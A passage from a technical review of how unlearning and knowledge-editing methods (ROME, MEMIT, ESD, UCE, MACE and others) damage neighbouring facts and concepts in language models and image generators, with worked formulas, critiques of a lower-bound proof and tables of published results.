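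Neither result proves that shared representations cause the damage, since similar facts might be fragile for some other reason. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came closer to a causal test by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles, using a technique from the biology experiment of Shilov and colleagues. During the last part of training, biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights. The length of this part varied across the models, from none of the training to all of it. The longer it was, the further apart the model's representations of biology and other subjects were.

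Wybitul and colleagues then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from all six models, and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the ordinarily trained model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the models with the best-separated representations. With the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The damage was greater in medicine, chemistry and environmental science than in subjects further from biology.

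This is the best evidence so far that shared representations are a cause of the damage, not just a correlate. It is not conclusive, because the special training may have changed other things about the models.

### A lower limit on the damage?

If targets and neighbors share representations, perhaps no method can remove one without harming the other. Wang and colleagues try to prove this for image generators. They define a concept's region as the set of internal activations produced by all prompts whose pictures show that concept. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

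$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_{\text{target}}\cap\bigcup R_{\text{other}}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_{\text{target}}\big)}$$

where vol stands for volume and every region is slightly widened, so that near misses count as overlap. Nobody can compute such volumes directly. Wang and colleagues instead run 50 prompts for each concept and count how many of the target's activations have a neighbor's activation close by. "Close" means no further than the typical distance between two of the target's own activations.

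By this measure, dogs have an overlap of 0.89, bears 0.82, horses 0.81, cats 0.77 and castles 0.27. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse region, whereas no single neighbor covers more than 12% of the castle region. These figures come from halfway through image generation. A fifth of the way through, castles had an overlap of 0.77, so a concept's overlap depends on the stage of generation.

The theorem relates two quantities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the changed model still draws the target, and let $\gamma$ be the average distance by which the removal moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem says that

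$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The constant $L$ comes from a smoothness assumption: if an activation moves by some distance, the probability that the picture shows the concept changes by at most $L$ times that distance. The proof has three steps.

1. Before the removal, prompts in the target's region produce the target. Afterwards they do so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so by the smoothness assumption each of these activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
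2. A share $\kappa$ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. The proof assumes that at least the same share of the prompts about other concepts land in this overlap, and that the removal moves them just as far.
3. If a share $\kappa$ of the prompts move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, the average movement is at least the product of the two.

Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at 0.174 by varying the wording of prompts. If a removal leaves at most a 5% chance of drawing a horse, the horse activations must have moved by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. With an overlap of 0.81, activations for other concepts must then move by at least 4.4 on average. For castles, with an overlap of 0.27, the minimum is 1.5.

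### Where the proof is weak

The second step is doubtful because it requires a share of the other concepts' prompts, whereas $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, and the two can be very different. Suppose a developer erases "Labrador". Nearly all of the Labrador region lies inside the dog region, so $\kappa$ is close to 1, but perhaps only one dog prompt in twenty falls in the Labrador region. The removal would then have to move 5% of the dog prompts rather than nearly all of them.

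Averaging over all other concepts makes the mismatch worse. The horse has seven neighbors among the 64 other concepts in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Even if every prompt about those seven fell in the overlap and no others did, the overlap would contain 11% of the prompts rather than 81%. Wang and colleagues state the assumption and justify it by supposing that prompts are spread evenly over each concept's region, but an even spread doesn't imply the assumption.

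The theorem also concerns only the movement of activations, so it doesn't show that pictures get worse. The smoothness assumption limits how much a picture can change when an activation moves a given distance, but it doesn't require the picture to change at all. An activation for "donkey" could in principle move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

Despite these objections, when a prompt about a neighbor produces the same activations as a prompt about the target, no change to how the model handles those activations can affect only one of them. *BARRIER* (2026) makes this argument for a method that shields chosen regions of activation space while erasing another. If a shielded region overlaps the one to erase, the erasure has to move the points in the overlap, which the shield holds in place, and adjusting the margins doesn't resolve the conflict.

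Wang and colleagues also test the theorem numerically. They measured how far STEREO, the most aggressive method they tested, moved the activations for neighbors of each target, and then solved the inequality for $L$ as if it were an exact equation. The values of $L$ for the five targets were between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they take this agreement as a sign that STEREO operates right at the limit. But they calculated $L$ from the same movements that the theorem is meant to predict, so the test shows only that movement was roughly proportional to overlap. For the other four methods, the values of $L$ varied by 24% to 57%.

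Even the agreement for STEREO depends on mixing measurements from two layers. The theorem requires overlap and movement to come from the same layer of the network, but Wang and colleagues took the overlap from one layer and the movement from another. With the overlaps they also report for the second layer, the fitted $L$ would range from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles, more than a threefold difference. The limit therefore gives a reason to expect a trade-off, but it is best not used to predict the size of that trade-off.

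### Thirteen methods, none of them clean

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods by removing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time. Averaged over the targets, no method both removed more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of the neighbors. The table shows seven of the methods. "Removed" is the share of pictures from direct prompts that no longer showed the target.

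| Method | Target removed | Neighbors preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

TRUST and CPE were designed to protect other concepts, and they come closest to achieving both aims. TRUST missed the 80% mark by less than 4 points and would have passed under a slightly looser standard. SLD steers the model during image generation without changing its weights, but it still damaged the neighbors badly, so the trade-off is evidently not limited to methods that change weights.

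Direct prompts make some methods look more effective than they are. When tested with direct prompts, SEOT, which also leaves the weights unchanged, removed 83% of the targets and preserved 85% of the neighbors. With indirect prompts, it still drew the target 24.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the original model.

### Results by target

If overlap causes the damage, neighbors of dogs should suffer more than neighbors of castles. They did with STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both removed at least 93% of every target:

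| Target | Overlap | Neighbors preserved, STEREO | Neighbors preserved, AdvUnlearn | Neighbors preserved, ESD | Target removed, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 72% | 87% | 66% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 67% | 58% | 95% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 63% | 94% | 75% |

ESD is an exception to the pattern, since it preserved the neighbors of dogs better than those of any other target. But it also left a quarter of the dogs in place, and it did the most harm to the neighbors of bears, the target it removed most thoroughly. Comparing targets is fair only if they were removed to about the same degree.

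Overlap between concepts doesn't explain all of the damage. Castles overlap little with other concepts, yet removing them with STEREO destroyed two thirds of the generator's ability to produce neighboring concepts. SEOT preserved 98% of that ability while removing castles almost completely, so much of the damage from STEREO was avoidable.

The five "neighbors" in the dog test (Labradors, puppies, huskies, beagles and retrievers) are all dogs, so STEREO's 2% looks more like success than damage. The castle's neighbors include palaces and cathedrals, which a developer would more plausibly want to keep. Some of the relationship between overlap and damage may reflect how many of the "neighbors" are really part of the target. The horse is a better test because donkeys, zebras and mules are not horses, although mares, foals and stallions are.

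Wang and colleagues later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average preservation of neighbors fell steadily as overlap increased, but only from 65% to 59%. The methods again removed some targets much less completely than others, which may have hidden a stronger effect.

Of the ten targets, only castles and snakes, the two with the least overlap, allowed any method to pass both the 90% and the 80% marks. The coefficient may therefore be useful as a warning before a removal, since it can be calculated from the original model alone. But a developer would have to measure it separately for each model. Castles have an overlap of 0.27 in the version of Stable Diffusion that Wang and colleagues mainly used and 0.72 in a larger version, SDXL. In FLUX, their substitute measure was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots,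 so it could not be used to distinguish neighbors from controls.

### From one target to many

Wang and colleagues removed only one target at a time, and Dolgova and Stich deleted many pictures but always from a single class, so neither study shows how damage grows over a list of a hundred celebrities. Their reasoning suggests that a neighbor that slightly resembles each of many targets could be highly vulnerable when all of them are removed, and that a varied list should do more harm than a repetitive one of the same length. Damage to any given neighbor should also level off once the targets cover all the directions it occupies.

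These expectations strictly hold only if the model's representations stay fixed. Training a deep network also changes its representations, so two arrows that are perpendicular before the first removal may not be perpendicular after the fiftieth.

Adding up the limits for single targets could count the same prompt twice, since a donkey prompt may lie in the overlap with horses and in the overlap with zebras. A better measure for many targets would reverse the overlap coefficient and measure the share of a neighbor's activations that lie close to any target on the list. A developer could compute this share for Bill Murray from the original model before erasing anyone. The share can only rise as the list grows, and it would rise slowly if the new names resembled the old ones. Whether it predicts the actual damage remains to be tested.

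Both studies also leave out interference between the changes, which can occur when developers use a formula to edit many facts and the edits share the same weights.

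## Changing many facts by editing a language model's weights

When a developer edits hundreds or thousands of facts in a language model, all the changes go into the same few weight matrices. The most common editing methods compute each change with a formula, and the same formula predicts the side effects, so editing is a good way to study how damage builds up. But edits replace one fact with another, so the results are only indirect evidence about deletion.

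Edited models fail in two ways that papers often report together. One is damage to neighbors, in which the model gives wrong answers about subjects close to the edited ones. The model may also collapse and do badly at everything, including writing a coherent sentence.

### A layer as a linear memory

Each layer of a GPT model contains a small network that processes one token at a time and has two weight matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a memory. Its input is a key $k$, a vector that represents the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower. Its output is a value $v=Wk$, which encodes the model's information about that subject. Later layers select the part needed to answer a given question.

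They based this view on an experiment with GPT-2 XL. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original internal vectors one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the outputs of the small networks around that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the outputs of the attention modules, which bring in information from other tokens, recovered 1.6.

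ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this, first computes the subject's key by averaging over about 50 texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, while penalizing changes to what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. Finally, it changes $W$ so that the key produces the new value.

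### The formula for one fact

Put all the keys the model has learned side by side in a matrix $K$, and their values in $V$. Assume that training found the $W$ with the smallest squared error, which satisfies

$$WKK^T=VK^T$$

ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that keeps this error as small as possible while meeting the condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ exactly, where $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject and $v_*$ the new value. The standard method for such problems (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

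$$\hat WKK^T=VK^T+\Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives $(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^T$. The condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^TC^{-1}}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. To find the side effect on another subject with key $k$, multiply both sides by $k$. Its value shifts by

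$$\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that the other subject receives. It is 1 if that subject's key is the same as $k_*$ and 0 if the two keys are at a right angle after adjusting for $C$.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each key is a vector of two numbers with length 1, $C$ is the identity matrix (so it has no effect), and the value is a single score, positive for "Paris" and negative for "Rome". The share is then the cosine similarity of the two keys. The original weights are (5, 0), and each of three edits changes its subject's score by 5. The Louvre is an unedited neighbor.

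| | Eiffel Tower (0.6, 0.8) | Notre-Dame (0.8, −0.6) | Orsay Museum (0.8, 0.6) | Louvre (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| After moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome | −2 | 4 | −0.8 | 2 |
| After moving Notre-Dame to Rome | −2 | −1 | −2.2 | −2 |
| After moving the Orsay back to Paris | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2 |

The first edit lowers the Louvre's score by 0.6 × 5 = 3, but the model still places it in Paris. The second lowers it by another 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the model now places it in Rome. The shifts add up because both edits push toward Rome and both keys are similar to the Louvre's. Notre-Dame's key is at a right angle to the Eiffel Tower's, so the second edit leaves the first one intact.

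By this point the model also places the Orsay Museum in Rome, so the developer edits the weights to move it back to Paris. That raises the Louvre's score by 4, which cancels the second shift. But it also returns the Eiffel Tower and Notre-Dame to Paris, undoing both edits. Making all three edits at once wouldn't help, because two weights can't satisfy three independent constraints. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold far more independent edits, but still a limited number.

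The matrix $C$ reduces some of this damage. Suppose most keys in the model lie mainly along the first direction, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The first edit then lowers the Louvre's score by 1.0 instead of 3, because the formula changes the weights less along directions that many subjects use. But a subject with the unusual key (0, 1) loses 5.5 instead of 4. So $C$ limits the average damage but can increase the damage to a neighbor whose key lies in a rarely used direction.

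ROME did little harm to neighbors when it made one edit at a time. The share of CounterFact neighborhood prompts that GPT-2 XL passed fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the share fell from 83.0% to 78.9% with ROME and to 10.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it gave medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. Two older editing methods also caused the model to describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

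### MEMIT and the first 10,000 edits

Later in 2022, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which makes thousands of edits in one step. The largest earlier test they knew of had covered 75. MEMIT drops the exact condition and minimizes the error on old and new facts together. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the gaps between the new values and what the layer currently produces, the change to the weights is

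$$\Delta=RK_1^T\,(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but includes a factor that sets how much the old facts count. With a larger factor, the edits do less damage but also change their own subjects less. If $C_0$ is 0.25 times the identity in the example above, moving the Eiffel Tower changes its score by 4 instead of 5, and the Louvre's score falls by 2.4 instead of 3. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J).

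The table shows the results of inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. The middle column is the share of edited facts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Method | New answer preferred | Neighborhood prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 73.7% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 46.9% |
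| MEND, which trains a second network to predict edits | 15.7% | 83.0% |

On GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, MEMIT lowered the neighborhood score by a similar amount, from 81.6% to 70.8%. A model that knew nothing might pass about half of these two-answer prompts, and by that measure GPT-J's 10-point drop was nearly a third of its margin over guessing. MEND preserved neighboring facts because it changed almost nothing.

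A second experiment helps to separate harm to neighboring facts from general damage. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a collection of questions and answers, into GPT-J and tested it on randomly chosen unrelated facts. Accuracy on the unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME. MEMIT therefore seems to have harmed neighboring facts while sparing unrelated ones, though the two experiments used different facts and scoring. ROME had destroyed the model, so its neighborhood score of 50.2% is not evidence of specific harm to neighbors. The fine-tuned model also produced badly repetitive text, which suggests general damage.

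The MEMIT experiments test, in part, the idea that a varied list of targets does more harm than a repetitive one. Meng and colleagues mixed two types of fact in sets of up to 700 edits, and the results were close to the average of the two types edited separately. This seems to count against the idea, but the test is limited because they varied the relations and the broad classes of subjects and answers, while in this model of memory the damage depends on how similar the individual subjects' keys are.

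### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tracked models through long runs of edits made one at a time. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and never edited the same subject twice.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first. Meanwhile, the neighborhood score fell steadily, the model began to forget earlier edits, and it got worse at general language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model lost almost all the earlier edits at once and failed the general tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

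With MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits and forgot about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. Its performance on the general tasks held up while its neighborhood score declined, which is the study's best evidence of damage concentrated on neighbors. With ROME, both declined together, so general damage to the model probably caused some of the loss on neighborhood prompts.

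Gupta and colleagues measured the neighborhood score on the neighbors of the most recent edits. Because the tested facts changed throughout the run, the curve can't show how forgetting grows across a fixed set of kept facts. Their count of forgotten edits comes closer to showing this because they tested the same facts repeatedly, but a newly inserted false fact may be more fragile than one the model learned in training.

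### When one edit is enough

Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's sudden breakdowns to edits to particular facts, which they call disabling edits. Such an edit did just as much damage when it was the first one made to the model. On average, a disabling edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. MEMIT's breakdowns came from accumulated damage, since the edit that triggered one did no such harm when it was made first.

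*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) tested how often a single edit disables a model. It used ROME to make CounterFact edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and flagged copies that had become extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. It found 77 such edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. If the test covered all of CounterFact, about one edit in 260 disables GPT-J. A random series of edits would then have a 32% chance of including a disabling edit within the first 100 and a 98% chance within the first 1,000, which fits the range that Gupta and colleagues found. Much of ROME's apparent limit on the number of edits may therefore have been due to a few facts that happened to be among those edited.

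The likely cause is a flaw in ROME itself. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites work that attributes the problem to ROME's use of two different key vectors. ROME's formula divides by $k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive when the same key appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$. With two different keys, the result can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update very large.

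KN, a method that changes individual neurons, was even more destructive. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight of their tasks, including summarizing and reasoning. The tasks were unrelated to the edited fact, so this too was a general collapse.

Checking a handful of other facts is a poor way to tell whether an edit has caused such a collapse. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, the model scored perfectly on leaving other facts unchanged but got only 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing earns about 50%. After another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, the model scored zero on leaving other facts unchanged but still got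 71% on PIQA.

### Interference and superposition

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula for one edit to a whole sequence. After $n$ edits, the value of an unedited fact $j$ has shifted by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i,\qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^TC^{-1}k_j}{k_i^TC^{-1}k_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own subject's value. Each term is the side effect of one edit, as in the Louvre example. The sum closely resembles the one that Dolgova and Stich derived for classifiers, in which a neighbor inherits a share of the change to each deleted example.

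The interference is zero for every fact only if all the keys are at right angles after the adjustment by $C$. This is impossible if a layer stores more subjects than it has dimensions. Three neurons can hold three features in perpendicular directions, but holding six requires directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for pairs drawn from 128 subjects in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, and a few were large. Every layer of every model had some overlap, though larger models had less.

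This pattern could produce both kinds of failure. The few large values of $p$ harm particular neighbors, while the many small ones disturb everything a little, which could add up to general collapse over enough edits.

Hu and colleagues argue that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, without limit. That seems too pessimistic for unrelated facts. Their measured values of $p$ center on zero, so some shifts are positive and others negative. Suppose 100 edits each have a $p$ of 0.05 or −0.05 with some kept fact, and each changes its own subject by one unit in the same direction. If the signs are random, the total shift is typically about 0.5 units. If the kept fact is a neighbor of all 100 targets and every $p$ is positive, the total is 5 units. Editing a list of related targets should therefore disproportionately harm facts that resemble all of them, unless the earlier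 edits have already made part of the change that the later ones would make.

The clearest example from Hu and colleagues is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Their $p$ is 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, so an edit there that changes one writer's native language to French does the same to the other's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how closely related the two writers are, but the spelling may be a simpler explanation. Both names end in "kovsky", ROME takes its key from the last token, and the first layer has mixed in little information from earlier tokens. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which also have a $p$ of 1.00, both end in ".1". Shared endings may matter less in the later layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Still, a developer who looks for neighbors only by meaning could overlook names that end alike.

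### Several facts about one subject

The key represents the subject and not the question, so all facts about the Eiffel Tower share nearly the same key, and $p$ between them is close to 1. A second edit about the tower replaces the entire value the first one wrote, and the first fact is kept only if the new value happens to contain it.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested whether edits to facts about the same subject interfere with each other, using six editing methods and three models. They built a collection of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, because CounterFact rarely has more than one fact per subject. ROME, MEMIT and a method closely related to MEMIT all did much worse when the edits shared a subject than when each had its own. If the last edit in a sequence concerned the same subject as the first, the first was far more likely to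 fail. Editing all the facts at once did not solve the problem. In the linear model, a layer that has to produce two different values from one key can only output something in between.

A pilot test on GPT-J with up to three edits per subject found no change in the neighborhood score, which covers only other subjects, or in the general quality of the model's text. Duan and colleagues measured the loss of edited facts, but the same reasoning applies to unedited facts. Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could also disturb its answers about the tower's height. When someone removes a single private fact about a person, the other facts about that person may be the neighbors most at risk.

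### Collisions and accumulated noise

Edits to different subjects can also interfere with one another. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, used MEMIT to make 200, 500 and 1,000 edits at once. In Llama 2, the share of edits that worked fell from 98.5% to 90.0% and then 86.8%. In a DeepSeek model, it fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%. They attribute these drops to "embedding collisions", in which the vectors for different edits are too similar to keep apart. They report that collision scores rose with the number of edits.

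However, the scores appear to be totals over all edited facts. In Llama 2, one score rose from 0.19 to 0.72 while the number of facts rose fivefold, so the average per fact did not increase. A longer list gives each fact more others to collide with, but the facts are not necessarily more alike. Dai and colleagues also found that over 90% of failed edits ranked in the top half on at least one of three collision scores, but if the scores were independent, 87.5% of all edits would do so by chance. On each of the two basic scores, around 70% of failed edits ranked in the top half, compared with an expected 50%, which modestly supports their explanation. These results concern failed edits, so they provide little evidence about harm to neighbors.

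In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) split each update into two vectors. One determines which inputs trigger the update, and the other determines what it adds to the output. A question about an edited subject triggers that subject's update strongly and many others weakly. The researchers call the sum of these unwanted contributions superimposed noise. Its size depends on how often inputs trigger the wrong updates and how much the added vectors overlap. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, editing success declined as the noise grew, and dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Null-space editing, a method designed to keep updates from responding to unrelated inputs, reduced the noise but did not stop the decline.

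The overlap between the added vectors could matter a great deal for removal. Edits that insert a hundred different answers push the output in many directions. If a developer instead makes "I don't know" the new answer to a hundred questions, as Li and colleagues suggest, the edits probably all push in a similar direction. If a fact the developer wants to keep weakly triggers many of these edits, their effects would add up and push the model's answer toward "I don't know". This follows from the formula, but Cao and colleagues tested only ordinary edits.

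### Explanations of general collapse

Two papers from 2026 examine how edits change the weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular directions can be ordered from the most stretched to the least. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most stretched directions. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the disruption closely tracks the decline in both general ability and editing success. Filtering out the parts of each update that would disturb these directions preserved much more of the model's ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

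Xu and colleagues point to the matrix's norm and its condition number, which is the largest stretch divided by the smallest nonzero one. Both rose sharply under ROME and MEMIT. The researchers multiply the matrix by a rotation instead of adding to it, which leaves both numbers unchanged. They report that the edited models kept about 96% of their general abilities. But a random rotation would also preserve both numbers while scrambling every value in the memory, so the method's success must also depend on choosing a rotation that moves the old values as little as possible.

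Both papers explain why an edited model falls apart. Neither explanation predicts that the Louvre will suffer more than a lighthouse.

### The largest tests

Researchers have since tested far more than 10,000 edits, but they have mostly stopped measuring the effects on neighboring facts. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports a test with 100,000 zsRE facts, when most evaluations stopped at around 3,000. Models edited with two leading methods lost general ability sharply after 20,000 edits, and a carefully arranged form of fine-tuning did better. The standard zsRE check uses an unrelated fact rather than a neighboring one, so results like these show whether a method avoids general collapse.

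The definitions have changed in the same way. *HoReN* (2026), *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) all define the preservation of other facts using questions unrelated to the edits, which this report calls controls.

MEMIT's neighbor scores of 73.7% and 70.8% after 10,000 edits are still the clearest reference points. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) found that all the existing methods it tested were notably poor at preserving other facts after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

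Even these scores may overstate how well edited models retain neighboring facts. In one MEMIT experiment in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), the model passed 81% of neighborhood prompts by the usual comparison of two answers but only 56% when scored on accuracy. Cao and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which GPT-2 XL collapsed after a long run of ROME edits. It still scored 84.6% on what appears to be the usual comparison, higher than the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured for the unedited model, but only 0.4% when the right answer had to be its first choice.

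### From editing to deletion

The interference formula applies to any change in a value, whether or not the change installs a new fact, so a developer could use it before a removal. The developer would compute $p$ between each target and each kept subject, which requires only the original model and a sample of text, and then test the subjects with the largest totals first. However, the formula predicts shifts inside one layer, not how many answers will change.

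The measured scores transfer less well to deletion, because they record how far neighbors move toward the answer that the edit installed. A deletion installs no new answer, so its damage might instead appear as refusals, vague replies or assorted errors, and the neighborhood test would miss most of these.

Edits may also hide a fact less reliably than their success rates imply. After Dai and colleagues made 200 edits to Llama 2, putting 50 tokens of other text before each question lowered the share of edits that worked from 98.5% to 77.4%. A failed edit doesn't always bring back the old answer, but anyone who uses edits to remove facts should repeat the test with other text before the question.

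## Removing many concepts from an image generator

Image generators process prompts through weight matrices, so they can be edited with formulas similar to those for editing facts. As the list of targets grows, the generator may draw neighboring concepts badly, draw everything badly, or still draw some of the targets. Papers often report scores that combine these problems, and most comparisons come from researchers promoting their own methods.

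Most work on long lists builds on three procedures, ESD, UCE and MACE.

### ESD: training away from a concept

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in 2023. It trains the generator to respond to a target's name by doing the opposite of what it did before. At each step of image generation, the model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. Let $\epsilon_0(c)$ be the original model's prediction when the prompt names the target $c$, and $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ its prediction when the prompt is empty. ESD trains a copy of the model to predict

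$$\epsilon_0(\varnothing)-\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_0(c)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing)\big]$$

whenever the prompt names the target. The bracket is the push that the name normally gives, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the copy pushes the other way. Suppose a prediction has only two numbers, (2, 1) for an empty prompt and (3, 1) for "Bill Clinton". With $\gamma=1$, the copy learns to predict (1, 1) for Clinton.

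This training goal has no term for other concepts, so Murray's pictures can change along with Clinton's. Even one removal can do visible harm. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase guns. The model's score for drawing cameras fell from 93% to 68%, while its score for umbrellas fell only from 96% to 93%.

ESD removes one concept at a time by design. A developer can extend it to a list of concepts by picking one at random for each training step, as Tu and colleagues did, or by running it on one concept after another.

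### UCE: one formula for the whole list

UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2024) needs no training. It changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the unfinished picture. In each of these layers, one matrix turns each word's vector into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the word adds there.

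As Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, describe it, UCE balances two aims. It pulls the output for each target toward the output for a harmless replacement, and it holds the outputs for a list of kept concepts where they were. Let $e_i$ be the vector of a target, $g_i$ that of its replacement and $p_j$ that of a kept concept. The new matrix $W'$ minimizes

$$\sum_i\|W'e_i-Wg_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|W'p_j-Wp_j\|^2$$

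Lu and colleagues solve the same kind of problem in one step of MACE. Rearranging their solution gives the change to the matrix:

$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_i W(g_i-e_i)\,e_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_ie_i^T+\lambda\sum_j p_jp_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula, with the kept concepts in place of the sample of old facts. One calculation covers a list of any length.

Protecting concepts by name can increase the damage to concepts that aren't on the list. In an invented example, Clinton is the vector (0.6, 0.8) and Murray is (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change to the weights that redirects Clinton moves Murray's output 96% as far as Clinton's. If Murray is protected, the formula gives a change that redirects Clinton fully and leaves Murray alone, but this change is large because the two vectors are nearly parallel. A third celebrity at (0.28, 0.96), who is on neither the removal list nor the protected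 list, then moves 2.1 times as far as Clinton, compared with 94% as far if Murray were not protected.

UCE also harms look-alikes when it removes only one concept. After Li and colleagues used it to erase the tench, a freshwater fish, the score for goldfish fell from 98% to 60% and the score for dolphins from 100% to 91%.

### MACE: one adapter per target

Lu and colleagues designed MACE for long lists. It deals with a problem that both older methods largely ignore, which is that the words around a name also carry information about it. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the one that marks the end of the text, and the generator still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with the surrounding words:

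1. Apply a formula like UCE's to the words around each target. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get roughly the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead.
2. Generate eight pictures of each target and mark where the target appears in them.
3. Train a separate adapter for each target, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. The training weakens the link between the target's name and the marked region. It concentrates on the later steps of image generation, because changing the early outline would affect every celebrity named Bill.
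4. Merge the adapters with another formula. It looks for one matrix that gives each adapter's output for that adapter's target and the original output for other text.

Lu and colleagues tested partial versions on the list of 100 celebrities. The table shows how often a detector recognized the person in the picture.

| Version | 100 erased celebrities | 100 kept celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
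| Surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
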